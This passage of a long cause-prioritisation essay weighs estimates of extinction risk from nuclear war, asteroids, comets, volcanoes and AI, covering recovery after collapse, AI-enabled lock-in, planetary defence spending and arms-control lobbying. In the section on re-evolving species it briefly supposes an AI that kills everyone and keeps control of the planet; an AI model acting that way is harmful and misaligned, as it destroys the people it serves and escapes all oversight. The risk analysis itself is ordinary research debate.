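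Someone who thinks the first surveyor is incompetent should give that estimate less weight. A geometric mean instead gives enormous influence to the smallest estimate. If Grilo's estimate from past wars had been a million times lower, his final figure would have fallen a thousandfold, although nobody could tell those two estimates apart by looking at the record. The arithmetic mean would have stayed almost the same. A forum author who usually recommends the geometric mean told Grilo that the arithmetic mean was more appropriate for his fitted war curves, but Grilo kept the median.

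The arithmetic mean is the better choice for deciding where to spend money, with less weight on any estimate that seems poor. The following table shows the mean of Grilo's final nuclear figure and the superforecasters' rate. The AI risk stays at his 1 in 100,000 a year.

| Credence in the superforecasters' nuclear rate | Yearly nuclear extinction risk | AI risk ÷ nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 × 10^-12 | 1.69 million |
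| 1 in a million | 9.5 × 10^-12 | 1.05 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 × 10^-10 | 28,000 |
| 1% | 3.6 × 10^-8 | 280 |
| 10% | 3.6 × 10^-7 | 28 |

A donor who is 99% sure that Grilo is right, and gives the remaining 1% to the superforecasters, should therefore still use a nuclear risk about 6,000 times Grilo's estimate. To keep a ratio close to 1.69 million, the donor would have to be almost certain that the superforecasters are wrong.

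Treating AI the same way makes almost no difference. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, or about 1.1 × 10^-5 a year, which is very close to Grilo's guess.

### Whether asteroids need the same correction

The possibility of error applies to natural risks too, but it needn't raise them all by the same amount. Ord and colleagues use asteroids as an example of a comparatively well-understood system. Astronomers can predict orbits using well-tested laws of gravity and can count the objects that might hit Earth. They can't predict nearly as well how many people would survive an impact.

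The known frequency of impacts limits how wrong an estimate of their extinction risk can be. The yearly chance of an impact by an object wider than 10 kilometres is at most about 1.3 × 10^-10 on Ord's figures. Giving 1% credence to the idea that every such impact would kill everyone adds at most 1.3 × 10^-12 to the yearly extinction risk. That is about 60 times the figure Grilo takes from Salotti, which is a large correction but only a hundredth of the correction for nuclear war.

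The superforecasters' estimate for non-human causes can't be mainly about asteroids. They gave those causes a 0.0014% chance of ending humanity by 2050, or 5 × 10^-7 a year. That is six times the yearly chance that any asteroid wider than a kilometre will hit Earth, so even if every such impact killed everyone, those impacts would account for only a sixth of the estimate.

Volcanoes are a more plausible source, because researchers still disagree about how often the largest eruptions happen and how much they cool the planet. The fossil record also can't rule out the superforecasters' rate, which is below the ceiling of about 1.1 × 10^-6 a year implied by the survival of the genus *Homo*. Giving that rate 1% credence, as with nuclear war, makes the natural risk about 5 × 10^-9 a year.

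The ratio of nuclear to natural extinction risk depends heavily on which corrections are made. By Grilo's figures, nuclear extinction risk is 270 times the risk from comets. Correcting only the nuclear figure raises the ratio to about 1.6 million, while also allowing for deadlier impacts lowers it to about 27,000. If natural risk includes volcanoes and the superforecasters' estimates get 1% credence for both nuclear and natural risk, the ratio is only about seven.

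## Lasting damage without extinction

Grilo's ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk covers only futures in which everyone dies, and correcting errors in his calculation would not change that. He treats near-term extinction risk as a good guide to how much nuclear war matters for the long-term future, though he calls this a crucial question that needs more research. Carl Shulman thinks extinction risk leaves out most of the danger. If Shulman is right, it is a much worse guide for nuclear war than for AI.

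### Shulman's objection

Shulman agrees with Grilo that Ord's nuclear estimate is too high and that people shouldn't focus on nuclear war as a direct cause of extinction, which he has long argued himself. But he objects that a war that devastated Russia and the NATO countries, while leaving billions of people alive, could still wreck international cooperation and destroy liberal institutions that might not develop again. It would also determine which states were left to shape the future.

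Shulman argues that if a war ruined the NATO economies and the supply chains for advanced chips, China could dominate the world just as powerful AI was arriving. AI could then make one dictator's values permanent, which researchers call lock-in. He also worries that a government would release a hidden arsenal of biological weapons during the war. Neither danger depends on a severe nuclear winter, so settling the dispute about soot wouldn't remove them.

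Grilo asked for evidence about the biological weapons, and there is some. According to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing such weapons for decades, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. A great power can therefore run such a programme in breach of a treaty. It is less clear that its leaders would ever release the whole arsenal, since the diseases could spread back and kill their own people.

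Shulman still favours AI work and, to a lesser extent, work on biological risks. In the past he has favoured giving nuclear projects unconnected to AI less than 1% of what he would give to AI at the margin. He makes an exception for any project that could greatly reduce the chance of nuclear war at low cost, because it might save more lives today than the best global health charities and also improve the long-term future. But he considers such projects extremely scarce.

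### Grilo's replies

Grilo sees a pattern in arguments like Shulman's. People first point to the effects that researchers understand best, such as famine. When those turn out to be small, they move to obscure effects, such as how a war would change the values of future AI systems. This is a fair warning to anyone who used to justify nuclear work by the risk of famine and now needs another reason, but it is a weak reply to Shulman, who didn't start from famine. Obscure effects can also be large, and the case for worrying about AI itself depends on several steps that nobody has observed.

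Grilo also says he wouldn't be surprised if the chance of nuclear war causing an AI lock-in this century were below 1 in 100 million. Even a chance of 1 in 100 million would be more than 20 times the chance of nuclear extinction that his estimates imply for the same period. The figure also looks far too low. His own probabilities imply about a 4% chance that a nuclear war leaves the world short of food by 2100. The risk of lock-in would be that low only if fewer than about 1 in 4 million of those wars led to it, and nobody knows enough about politics after a nuclear war to justify such odds.

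A war could also make lock-in less likely, for example by delaying AI or by bringing down a government that would have used AI to stay in power. Shulman's argument holds only if the harmful cases outweigh these. He accepts that researchers have published little on what would happen if a dictatorship developed powerful AI, so the size of the net effect is very uncertain.

Grilo has a stronger case for doubting that the same projects would be best against both immediate and lasting harm. Plans to feed neutral countries during a nuclear winter could save a great many lives but would hardly affect who controlled AI afterwards. Shulman also makes this distinction. Preventing the war, however, would prevent both kinds of harm.

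Grilo's strongest reply is that people worried about lock-in can work on it directly, for example by trying to influence how AI develops or to strengthen democracy in China. He notes that forecasters on Metaculus thought an AI dystopia by 2050 was five times as likely as AI wiping people out. Their forecast doesn't show how much of the danger of dystopia comes from war, but a reliable way to stop anyone from seizing permanent power through AI would help whether or not a war happened.

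80,000 Hours also thinks it may be better to work directly on AI, biological or nuclear dangers than on preventing war between great powers in general. But it points out that tension between countries can lead them to neglect safety as they race to develop AI, even if they never fight. Some diplomacy between nuclear powers might therefore reduce AI risk too, and a donor could reasonably fund it for that reason.

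### Whether survivors would rebuild

Civilisation could also collapse and never recover. Grilo thinks a nuclear war is very unlikely to cause a global collapse. The largest area any country could destroy in a first strike is about 65,300 square kilometres, equal to 3.4% of the world's urban land. But area isn't a good measure of disruption. One reviewer of his post pointed out that a war could also bring down major governments, power grids, fuel supplies and the centres of finance and transport.

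There is little research on what would happen next. *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, addresses this gap. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the question for the Forethought Foundation, thinks that even a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would be fairly unlikely to lead directly to extinction. Such a catastrophe would leave 800,000 survivors, and a few hundred might be enough to repopulate the planet. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

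Her main reason is that survivors would live in scattered groups facing different dangers. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is:

*0.99^800 ≈ 1 in 3,000*

Rodriguez acknowledges that this underestimates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. Even a 1% chance of an event that would kill every group would raise the total risk from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 100. Her argument is therefore more reassuring about local famines and droughts than about the biological weapons that worry Shulman.

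Survivors would also need the right skills. Rodriguez describes well-equipped European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers didn't know how to find food there. But between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, and leftover supplies would give other survivors time to learn.

Survivors of a catastrophe would still have to rebuild modern technology. In a rough draft from 2019–20 that she released later, Rodriguez estimated that this would take 100 to 3,700 years, or up to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. Using these times and an upper limit on natural extinction risk based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, she put the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she guessed that recovery would take a couple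 of thousand years at most. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Existential Crunch, 2024) estimates about 5,000 years for people who had gone back to hunting and gathering.

Rodriguez's figures of 97% and 99.99% include the risk that a natural disaster wipes people out before they recover, but not the risk that they would fail to recover even with unlimited time. Farming began independently in several regions, so people would probably develop it again if the climate were suitable, but the industrial revolution happened only once. Under one set of pessimistic assumptions, Rodriguez calculates that industry would emerge an average of 90,000 years after farming. If natural extinction risk were at its upper limit, people would have roughly a 10% chance of dying out first.

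According to Existential Crunch, survivors would probably return to pre-industrial levels within a few thousand years, but it is much less certain that they would industrialize again. People have already burned much of the coal that was easy to reach, though ruined cities would contain plenty of refined metal. Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote the draft. Her main reason is that extreme global warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

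Repeated collapses could be worse than a single one. Ord thinks rebuilding would be easier and faster the second time. A critic of his argued that old books and machines would at best help survivors get back to where their ancestors were, whereas each collapse would use up more resources. Both could be right, because a fast first recovery doesn't guarantee a fast fifth one. If people had a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse, they would have only a 59% chance of recovering from five collapses in a row.

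### How much collapse adds to the risk

Ord has explained that he used a simple working assumption for several risks in *The Precipice*, including nuclear war and supervolcanoes. He supposed that a collapse was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, and that humanity had a 90% chance of recovering from it. A collapse without recovery would then be about as likely as direct extinction, so each would make up about half of the total existential risk. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war would therefore include about a 1 in 2,000 chance of direct extinction.

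The doubling holds only if collapse is about ten times as likely as extinction. Grilo puts the chance that a global food shortage kills everyone at 1 in a million. If he is right, collapse must be far more than ten times as likely as extinction, unless civilisation is almost certain to survive such a shortage. If, for example, one in ten of the global food shortages caused by nuclear war led to a worldwide collapse, these shortages would be 100,000 times as likely to cause collapse as extinction.

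| Chance that survivors never recover | Yearly risk of permanent collapse | Compared with Grilo's nuclear extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ord's working assumption) | 5.5 × 10^-6 | 930,000 times |
| 3% (Rodriguez's higher figure) | 1.7 × 10^-6 | 280,000 times |
| 0.01% (Rodriguez's lower figure) | 5.5 × 10^-9 | 930 times |

Even the most optimistic row gives a risk far above Grilo's estimate. It would match his figure only if about 1 in 9,000 global food shortages caused a collapse. His estimate may be a reasonable measure of the risk of direct extinction, but it is a poor proxy for the total risk of permanent damage to humanity's future.

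Ord says his doubling also leaves out how much a nuclear standoff raises other existential risks when it doesn't lead to war.

### Another intelligent species

Grilo argues that even extinction might not be a permanent loss, because another species as capable as humans could evolve. An asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and humans have evolved since. He therefore assumes that an equally capable species would take 66 million years on average to appear, and that disasters of that size are also 66 million years apart on average. He reasons that the disaster and the new species are equally likely to come first, and doubles the expected wait to 132 million years. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, and the new species has the same chance of appearing in any year, the chance that none ever appears is:

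*e^(−1000/132) ≈ 0.05%*

The doubling doesn't follow from his assumptions. If the chance is the same every year, evolution never builds up any progress that an asteroid could destroy. The average wait would stay at 66 million years, and the chance of no new species would fall to about 1 in 4 million. In reality a mass extinction could set evolution back a long way, but a constant yearly chance can't represent that.

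The 66-million-year figure is much more doubtful. It comes from a single case, and only a species that had built a technological civilisation could do the calculation. Animals have left abundant fossils for more than 500 million years, and only one species in that time has built such a civilisation, a record that would fit a much longer average wait.

| Average wait for an equally capable species | Chance that none appears in a billion years |
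|---|---|
| 132 million years | 0.05% |
| 500 million years | 14% |
| 1 billion years | 37% |
| 5 billion years | 82% |

A new intelligent species might evolve sooner if other apes survived the nuclear winter, because evolution could then continue from a species already much like humans. They might survive, since the worst nuclear winter in the study Grilo uses involves only about 1% as much soot as the disaster that killed the dinosaurs. But Grilo also has to assume that the new species would have values about as good as ours. He may be right, but we can't infer from human evolution how likely that is.

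His argument could also imply that comets are worse than nuclear war. A comet 100 kilometres wide could kill the animals from which a successor would have evolved, so the discount for re-evolution might not apply to it. The discount would then cut Grilo's nuclear figure to about 3 × 10^-15 a year but leave the comet risk at 2.2 × 10^-14, about seven times as high. This ranking depends on ignoring all the damage a war could do short of extinction.

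An AI that killed everyone and kept control of the planet could also stop another species from taking humanity's place. If the discount applied to nuclear war but not to AI, Grilo's 1.69 million-fold gap between them would grow to about 3.3 billion-fold. But if the AI broke down because people were no longer maintaining its power stations, as the RAND team expects with today's infrastructure, evolution would continue. Re-evolution would not remedy a permanent tyranny, because humans would still exist.

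### How the two comparisons change

Natural disasters can cause collapse too, so Ord applied the same doubling to supervolcanoes. But disasters large enough to do this are rarer. Grilo's probabilities imply that nuclear war causes a global food shortage about once in 1,800 years. Supervolcanoes erupt once in 17,000 years by the highest estimate, so even if every eruption caused a global food shortage, nuclear war would be about nine times as likely to cause one. Asteroids wider than a kilometre hit Earth far less often than once in 17,000 years. If Reisner's group is right about soot, nuclear war is no longer the more likely cause of famine, but its political dangers remain.

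In a nuclear war, cooperation between governments has already failed and they are using their worst weapons against each other. Hungry countries might also fight after an asteroid impact, but they would start with their alliances and leaders in place and a common problem to solve. Counting lasting damage therefore makes nuclear risk larger relative to natural risk, which weakens the case for ranking natural risk above nuclear risk.

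Counting lasting damage without extinction probably also narrows the gap between AI and nuclear war, although AI could cause such damage too. Shulman thinks extinction makes up a much larger share of the existential risk from AI than of the risk from nuclear war, so a broader measure should raise the nuclear figure by a larger factor. If the total existential risk from AI is ten times Grilo's estimate of AI extinction risk, it would be about 60 times the risk from nuclear war using Rodriguez's higher figure for failed recovery, and about 18,000 times using her lower figure.

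Those ratios leave out lock-in after a war, which could narrow the gap further. But that part of nuclear risk depends on AI. If people could prevent anyone from using AI to rule permanently, a nuclear war would be much less likely to end in a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

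## What can be done about natural and nuclear risks, and at what cost

A donor choosing between natural and nuclear risk needs to consider how much a donation would reduce each risk, as well as how large the risk is. Some large risks are very hard to reduce, and people have already dealt with most of the danger from some smaller ones, such as asteroids. Astronomers have found nearly all the biggest asteroids near Earth, so the next dollar spent looking for them buys much less protection against extinction than the first dollar did.

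### Finding and deflecting asteroids

A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times, and astronomers look for points of light that move against the stars. They calculate an orbit from those positions. The first orbit is imprecise, so they know only that the object will be somewhere in a long, narrow region of space on the day it passes Earth. If Earth lies inside that region, an impact is possible. New observations shrink the region, and while Earth is still inside it, the calculated chance of impact rises because Earth takes up more of it. Once Earth falls outside, the chance drops to almost nothing.

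A NASA-funded telescope spotted asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, and its small chance of hitting Earth grew for a while before further calculations ruled out a threat, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*.

When astronomers survey asteroids, they nearly always find that an object was never going to hit Earth, which lowers the estimated risk but saves nobody. A survey saves lives in the rare case where an asteroid is on course to hit and astronomers find it early enough for someone to deflect it.

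NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) gives these totals.

| Width | Found | Estimated still to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 kilometre | 874 | 50 | 95% |
| More than 140 metres | 11,373 | 14,000 | 45% |

If none of the 874 large asteroids is due to hit Earth in the next century, finding them has cut the estimated chance of such an impact to about a twentieth of what it was. A perfect survey could remove only that remaining twentieth. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* considers past and future detection separately, which is sensible because the cheap, valuable work has already been done.

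Most of the remaining work concerns asteroids that could devastate a region. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020, and NASA is only about halfway there. Its NEO Surveyor telescope will look for them in infrared light from space. *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reports that launch is expected in late 2027, and the inspector general thinks the telescope will need 10 to 12 years to finish the job. Preventing regional devastation is a good reason for a government to pay for the search, but an asteroid 140 metres wide can't end humanity, so very little of the benefit is a reduction in extinction risk.

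Early discovery matters because a small push needs time to work. If a spacecraft changed an asteroid's speed by 1 centimetre per second, that alone would shift the asteroid by about 3,200 kilometres in ten years. The push also changes how long the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun, which roughly triples the shift to about 9,500 kilometres. That is more than Earth's radius, so it could turn a direct hit into a miss. The same push a year before impact would move the asteroid by less than 1,000 kilometres.

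NASA's DART test showed that a spacecraft can deliver a push of this kind. The impact in 2022 shortened Dimorphos's orbit around its larger companion from 11 hours and 55 minutes to about 11 hours and 23 minutes, far more than the 73-second change NASA had set as the minimum for success. The asteroid's speed changed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. Much of the push came from rubble that flew backwards out of the crater, but researchers can't say exactly how much without knowing the mass of Dimorphos. The European Space Agency sent the Hera spacecraft to measure that mass. ABC News' *Europe's Hera spacecraft begins close inspections of asteroid rammed by NASA* (2026) reported in November that Hera had started work at Dimorphos.

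The method isn't practical for the asteroids that matter most for extinction. The same impact on one 10 kilometres wide would change its speed by only about a hundred-millionth of a metre per second, which would move it about 100 metres over a century. Turning it away from Earth in that time would take some 60,000 spacecraft like DART. Engineers would probably use nuclear explosives instead, which nobody has tried on an asteroid.

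No spacecraft is on standby for smaller objects either. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that, according to space officials, humanity currently has no way to deflect untracked asteroids large enough to destroy a city.

### What planetary defence costs

For five years after the 2005 mandate, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on its surveys. A decade of increases then raised the planetary defence budget to $150 million a year, according to the Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. For 2026, Congress gave NEO Surveyor alone $300 million (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). Congress also kept $20 million for OSIRIS-APEX, a mission to the asteroid Apophis that the White House had wanted to cancel. Apophis is about the size of the Empire State Building and will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029.

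NEO Surveyor's funding looks safe for 2027 as well. The White House has proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46%, but Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, found that the telescope would keep its funding. A House committee wants to give it at least $283.7 million, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*.

After that, NASA expects planetary defence funding to fall sharply, partly because it will have finished building the telescope and partly because it has no further missions planned to find or deflect asteroids. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) found that one full-time civil servant was overseeing the whole planetary defence office, with help from one contractor. So a program with hundreds of millions of dollars can still be short of people to plan what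 comes next. A donor looking for a neglected project in this field would do better to fund planning than another telescope.

### Long-period comets and Salotti's shelters

Astronomers can't catalogue long-period comets in the same way, because these comets spend nearly all their time too far away for telescopes to see. They come from the Oort cloud, a distant shell of icy bodies around the solar system, and may take hundreds of thousands of years to complete an orbit. Even a perfect catalogue of the objects now near Earth would leave out a comet due in 30 years.

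Salotti assumes about five years' warning of a comet 100 kilometres wide, but the warning could be longer. In 2021 astronomers announced the discovery of a comet more than 100 kilometres wide that will make its closest approach to the Sun in 2031, at about the distance of Saturn. That is nearly ten years' notice, and better telescopes should give more. The extra time would mainly help people build shelters. It wouldn't make deflection feasible, because such a comet has more than 200 million times the volume of Dimorphos.

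Salotti expects shelters that halve the risk to cost hundreds of billions of dollars to design and test, and the conditions he describes help explain why. The air outside would be hotter than 200°C, and a shelter would have to keep working for decades with no deliveries and no sunlight. An unforeseen slow fault, such as a nutrient gradually running out, could kill everyone inside after ten years. To find such faults, engineers would have to run test shelters with people living in them for a decade or more.

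Grilo's single figure of $182 billion would pay for NASA at its 2026 budget for six to seven years, or for NEO Surveyor at its 2026 rate for about 600 years. No private donor could fund the whole project, and hardly any government would fund it for a risk as small as Salotti estimates. The realistic options are much smaller, such as a design study or a test of one closed food system. Refuges for less extreme disasters could also be cheaper. Some proposed refuges would permanently house only about 100 people, but one that kept them alive through a nuclear winter might fail within days of a giant comet impact.

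### Volcanoes

Rising magma usually causes small earthquakes, lifts the ground and releases gas. Seismometers, satellite radar and gas sensors can detect these signs weeks or months before an eruption. In 1991 officials used such warnings to move tens of thousands of people away from Pinatubo before it erupted.

Monitoring volcanoes can't stop an eruption from cooling the planet. If an eruption threatens harvests worldwide, a warning helps only people who have a plan for food and enough time to carry it out. Many volcanoes also have few or no monitoring instruments.

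Stopping a large eruption would mean removing heat or gas from the magma. One proposal is to drill around a magma chamber and pump water through the hot rock, perhaps selling the heat as electricity. Even at 10 gigawatts, about the heat output of three large nuclear reactors, removing enough heat to solidify a thousand cubic kilometres of magma would take roughly 2,300 years. That much magma weighs about 2.4 trillion tonnes, and each kilogram gives off roughly 300,000 joules as it solidifies. Drilling in the wrong place might also weaken the rock above the magma.

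Researchers have also suggested two ways to limit the cooling after an eruption. Adding particles that make the sulphuric acid droplets in the cloud clump together might shorten the cooling, since larger droplets fall sooner. Releasing a short-lived greenhouse gas might offset some of it. Nobody has tested either idea at close to the necessary scale, and a mistake could affect every country's weather.

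Very little money goes to reducing the risk from large volcanic eruptions. The United States spends a few tens of millions of dollars a year on its volcano programme, mostly to protect nearby towns and aircraft, and no country has an office for globally disruptive eruptions comparable to NASA's office for asteroids. But neglect alone doesn't make a project worth funding, and the main obstacle to preventing or weakening eruptions is that nobody knows how. Better monitoring and plans for food shortages are much easier to justify.

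### Breaking the chain to nuclear extinction

Grilo estimates the risk of extinction from soot and famine by multiplying the probabilities of three steps (nuclear use, a global food shortage and extinction). Halving any one of these probabilities halves the estimate, so a donor can start with whichever is cheapest to halve.

Hotlines can affect both the first step and how far a war spreads afterwards. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. A hotline lets a leader explain an accident or a missile test before the other side responds. It is cheap, but it works only if leaders answer it and believe what they hear.

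Command safeguards help prevent mistaken and unauthorised launches. Coded locks can prevent a local commander from using a weapon alone, and a rule that two people must agree makes one person's error less dangerous. A government can also adopt a policy of not launching on the basis of a warning alone. That gives officers like Stanislav Petrov more time to discover a false alarm, but leaders must be confident that enough weapons would survive a real first strike.

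Arms limits reduce the number of weapons available in a war, and so the soot it could produce. Changing the targets could reduce soot without removing any weapons. Tan calculates that sparing cities would cut the soot from a war between the United States and Russia by 56%, from 19.9 to 8.8 Tg. This assumes that both sides would keep to the plan, which is doubtful in a nuclear war.

Food plans act on the last two steps. They can prevent a bad harvest from becoming a global shortage, and keep more people alive if one happens anyway. But they do nothing about the biological weapons and dictatorships that worry Shulman, unlike hotlines and safeguards, which make the war itself less likely.

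One objection to arms limits is that nuclear weapons deter conventional wars, so limits could lead to more of them. Tan includes the harm from these extra wars and finds that it is less than 0.001% of the benefit. He assumes that the average extra war would kill about 311,000 people, which seems far too low for a war between great powers. But even if it killed 100 million, the harm would still be only about 0.2% of the benefit he calculates. For the objection to change his conclusion, arms limits would have to cause far more extra wars than he assumes.

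### What lobbying for smaller arsenals might achieve

Tan's estimate for the campaign combines the chance of success, the harm that success would prevent and the cost. He gets the 17% by working out how often a year of effort ended in agreement in past negotiations on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments began those talks themselves, often because relations were good, so the record probably overstates the chances of outside lobbyists.

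He then makes a separate guess for each country. He begins with a 10% chance that lobbying for any policy succeeds, and lowers it to 1% because all three governments think their nuclear weapons are useful. After allowing for conditions in each country, he gets 0.7% for the United States, 0.3% for China and 0.1% for Russia. Multiplying these gives the 0.0000021%. His weighted average of the two approaches is 1.5%.

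To estimate the effect of an agreement, Tan assumes harm is proportional to the number of weapons. He compares wars in which each side fires 1,000 or more with wars in which each has only 350. Since limits on the three countries wouldn't affect a war between India and Pakistan, he concludes that the limits would remove 48% of the total expected harm.

Limiting the three countries to 350 warheads each could leave too few for extinction. They would have 1,050, and the other nuclear powers have about 1,000, for a total of about 2,050. At the middle soot rate, drawn from Xia and colleagues, it takes about 2,500 warheads to cause a global food shortage, so an agreement would remove almost all of the extinction risk from soot. If Toon's group is right, 320 warheads would be enough to cause a shortage, and the limits would help much less.

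The $17.6 million cost is the average of two guesses. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons would spend about $20.1 million over ten years at its 2021 rate. A new charity with ten people in each country, at $50,000 a year each, would spend $15 million in the same time. Putting the pieces together gives:

*1.5% × 48% ÷ $17.6 million ≈ 4 × 10^-10 of the risk per dollar*

Tan's published result is 9 × 10^-10, more than twice 4 × 10^-10, and his report doesn't explain the difference. Grilo uses the published figure. If he used 4 × 10^-10 instead, his ratio of 884 between lobbying and comet shelters would fall to about 400.

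Grilo's hundredfold discount is a guess, but there is good reason for some discount. When researchers make quick estimates for many projects, the top-ranked projects are partly the best ones and partly those with errors in their favour, so closer study usually lowers their estimates. After the discount, the entire $17.6 million campaign would remove about 0.016% of nuclear risk. This is equivalent to about a 1 in 3,000 chance of winning the agreement Tan describes, which seems more believable than 1.5%.

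Even 1 in 3,000 may now be too optimistic. Tan assumed that China could comply by not expanding beyond about 350 warheads. But Founders Pledge's *Is this a new nuclear arms race?* quotes an American commission's estimate that China passed 400 in 2021 and will have more than 700 by 2027. To comply now, China would have to destroy weapons it recently built, while the treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals has lapsed. The Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, points out that China usually stayed out of earlier agreements, so there is little precedent for this one.

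The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research has since set the campaign aside. In a later comment on the report, Tan recalled concerns that success was unlikely and that further work might lower the estimate by a couple of orders of magnitude, which is about the size of Grilo's discount. A less ambitious campaign, such as one for better hotlines or a review of launch procedures, could still be worthwhile because it wouldn't need three rival governments to give up weapons at the same time.

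### Whether government money makes private money less useful

80,000 Hours guesses that the world spends between $1 billion and $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, after adjusting for the quality of the work. Grilo's $4.04 billion is an average based on that range. Philanthropists give about $30 million, less than 1% of that average. Much of the money that grantmakers aligned with effective altruism had directed to nuclear risk by early 2024 went to work on nuclear winter.

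People draw opposite conclusions from these totals. *Long term cost effectiveness*, a study of foods for use after a catastrophe, argues that preventing nuclear war isn't neglected, because it has received decades of work and billions of dollars a year. If returns diminish, an additional private dollar should achieve little.

The other view is that the large budget makes private money more useful, because a small grant might change how governments spend a much larger sum. Suppose a $1 million campaign has a 5% chance of redirecting 1% of the $4.04 billion for one year. On average it would redirect about $2 million, twice what it cost. If the change lasted ten years, the average would be about $20 million.

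But money that moves from one nuclear project to another is worth less than new money. If the old project was half as good as the new one, redirecting $2 million is worth only as much as adding $1 million, and the one-year campaign breaks even. Governments also have their own reasons for what they buy, and defence contractors lobby them. A large budget increases what a successful campaign can achieve, but doesn't make success more likely.

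Work on natural risks can also gain leverage by influencing governments. When the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24% for 2026, supporters of space science sent Congress nearly 85,000 messages, and Congress rejected almost all the cuts. Kiraly, who works for the society that led the campaign, gives it much of the credit. Congress might have acted anyway, but if the campaign made even a small difference, it protected far more money than it spent. An analyst who gives nuclear projects a bonus for influencing governments should therefore give asteroid projects one too.

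Both sides have a point, because they are considering different projects. Government spending matters a great deal to a funder who wants to support the same work as governments, such as securing weapons material. It matters much less to a funder considering unofficial talks with Chinese officials or an independent study of how cities burn, which a government may be unwilling or badly placed to pay for. Some nuclear work is therefore severely short of money even though the field as a whole is not.

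The dispute affects AI's lead over nuclear war more than nuclear war's lead over comets, because Grilo uses total spending to calculate only the first lead.

### Food and shelters for several disasters

A nuclear war, a large volcanic eruption and an asteroid impact can all block sunlight and ruin harvests. Survivors would need much the same help in each case, so some projects reduce both natural and nuclear risk.

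| Measure | Nuclear winter | Large eruption | 10 km impact | 100 km comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms limits and hotlines | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sky surveys | No | No | Yes, for asteroids | Some extra warning |
| Food plans | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only inside shelters |
| Self-sufficient shelters | Only if ready in advance | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

Storing enough food to feed the whole world for several years would cost trillions of dollars, and buying it quickly would raise prices for people who are already hungry. *Food without sun* discusses foods that don't depend on sunlight, including bacteria grown on natural gas, sugar made from plant fibre, and nutrients extracted from the leaves of dead plants. ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after disasters, argues that planning for such foods now would save lives very cheaply.

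Simpler steps could also help. In a mild or moderate disaster, people could eat crops meant for livestock, waste less, plant hardier varieties and keep food moving between countries. In *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (2024), Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, including Grilo, modelled these choices for a nuclear winter with 150 Tg of soot. They found that adaptation and trade could do a great deal to limit famine.

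In 2024 the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research estimated the value of persuading governments to prepare for a disaster that cools the world's land by at least 1°C. It put the chance of such a disaster at about 1 in 400 a year, with most of the risk coming from volcanoes. Experts it surveyed gave two people working for five years a 25% chance of achieving a significant policy breakthrough in one country. On that basis, spending about $1 million would prevent an average of 6,000 deaths, at about $170 each.

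The Centre has assessed three kinds of project using the same unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to death, illness or injury. For asteroids, *Shallow Report on Asteroids* (Tan, 2022) estimated the benefit of lobbying for better defences. The last column compares each project with the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives.

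| Project | DALYs prevented per $100,000 | Compared with GiveWell's charities |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for asteroid defence | 1,352 | 2 times |
| Lobbying for food preparedness | 24,000 | 30 times |
| Lobbying for smaller arsenals, after Grilo's discount | 33,400 | 50 times |
| The same, before the discount | 3.34 million | 5,000 times |

Before the discount, nuclear lobbying looks about 2,500 times as good as asteroid lobbying. Afterwards it looks about 25 times as good, and is roughly level with food preparedness. The Centre now considers food policy more promising than nuclear lobbying. All these figures measure deaths and ill health rather than extinction, so a donor who cares only about extinction can't use them as they are.

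That difference also explains much of a disagreement between the Centre and ALLFED. The Centre expects most of the harm to come from cooling of 1 to 4°C, when the world could still grow enough food if countries shared it, so it prefers to fund policy work on trade and distribution. ALLFED thinks large nuclear wars are more likely than the Centre does, and that the most extreme disasters matter most for the long-term future. It wants more research on new foods, even though they could supply only about 19% of the world's calories if trade collapsed.

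ALLFED's focus is better for reducing extinction risk. Nobody expects 2°C of cooling to kill everyone, but after 150 Tg of soot there might not be enough ordinary food for everyone, however well people shared it. Grilo thinks better distribution is generally a better way to save lives than new foods, but he agrees that extra production would be crucial in a disaster that severe. The main doubt is how much extinction risk there is for new foods to reduce, since countries such as Australia might still grow a surplus.

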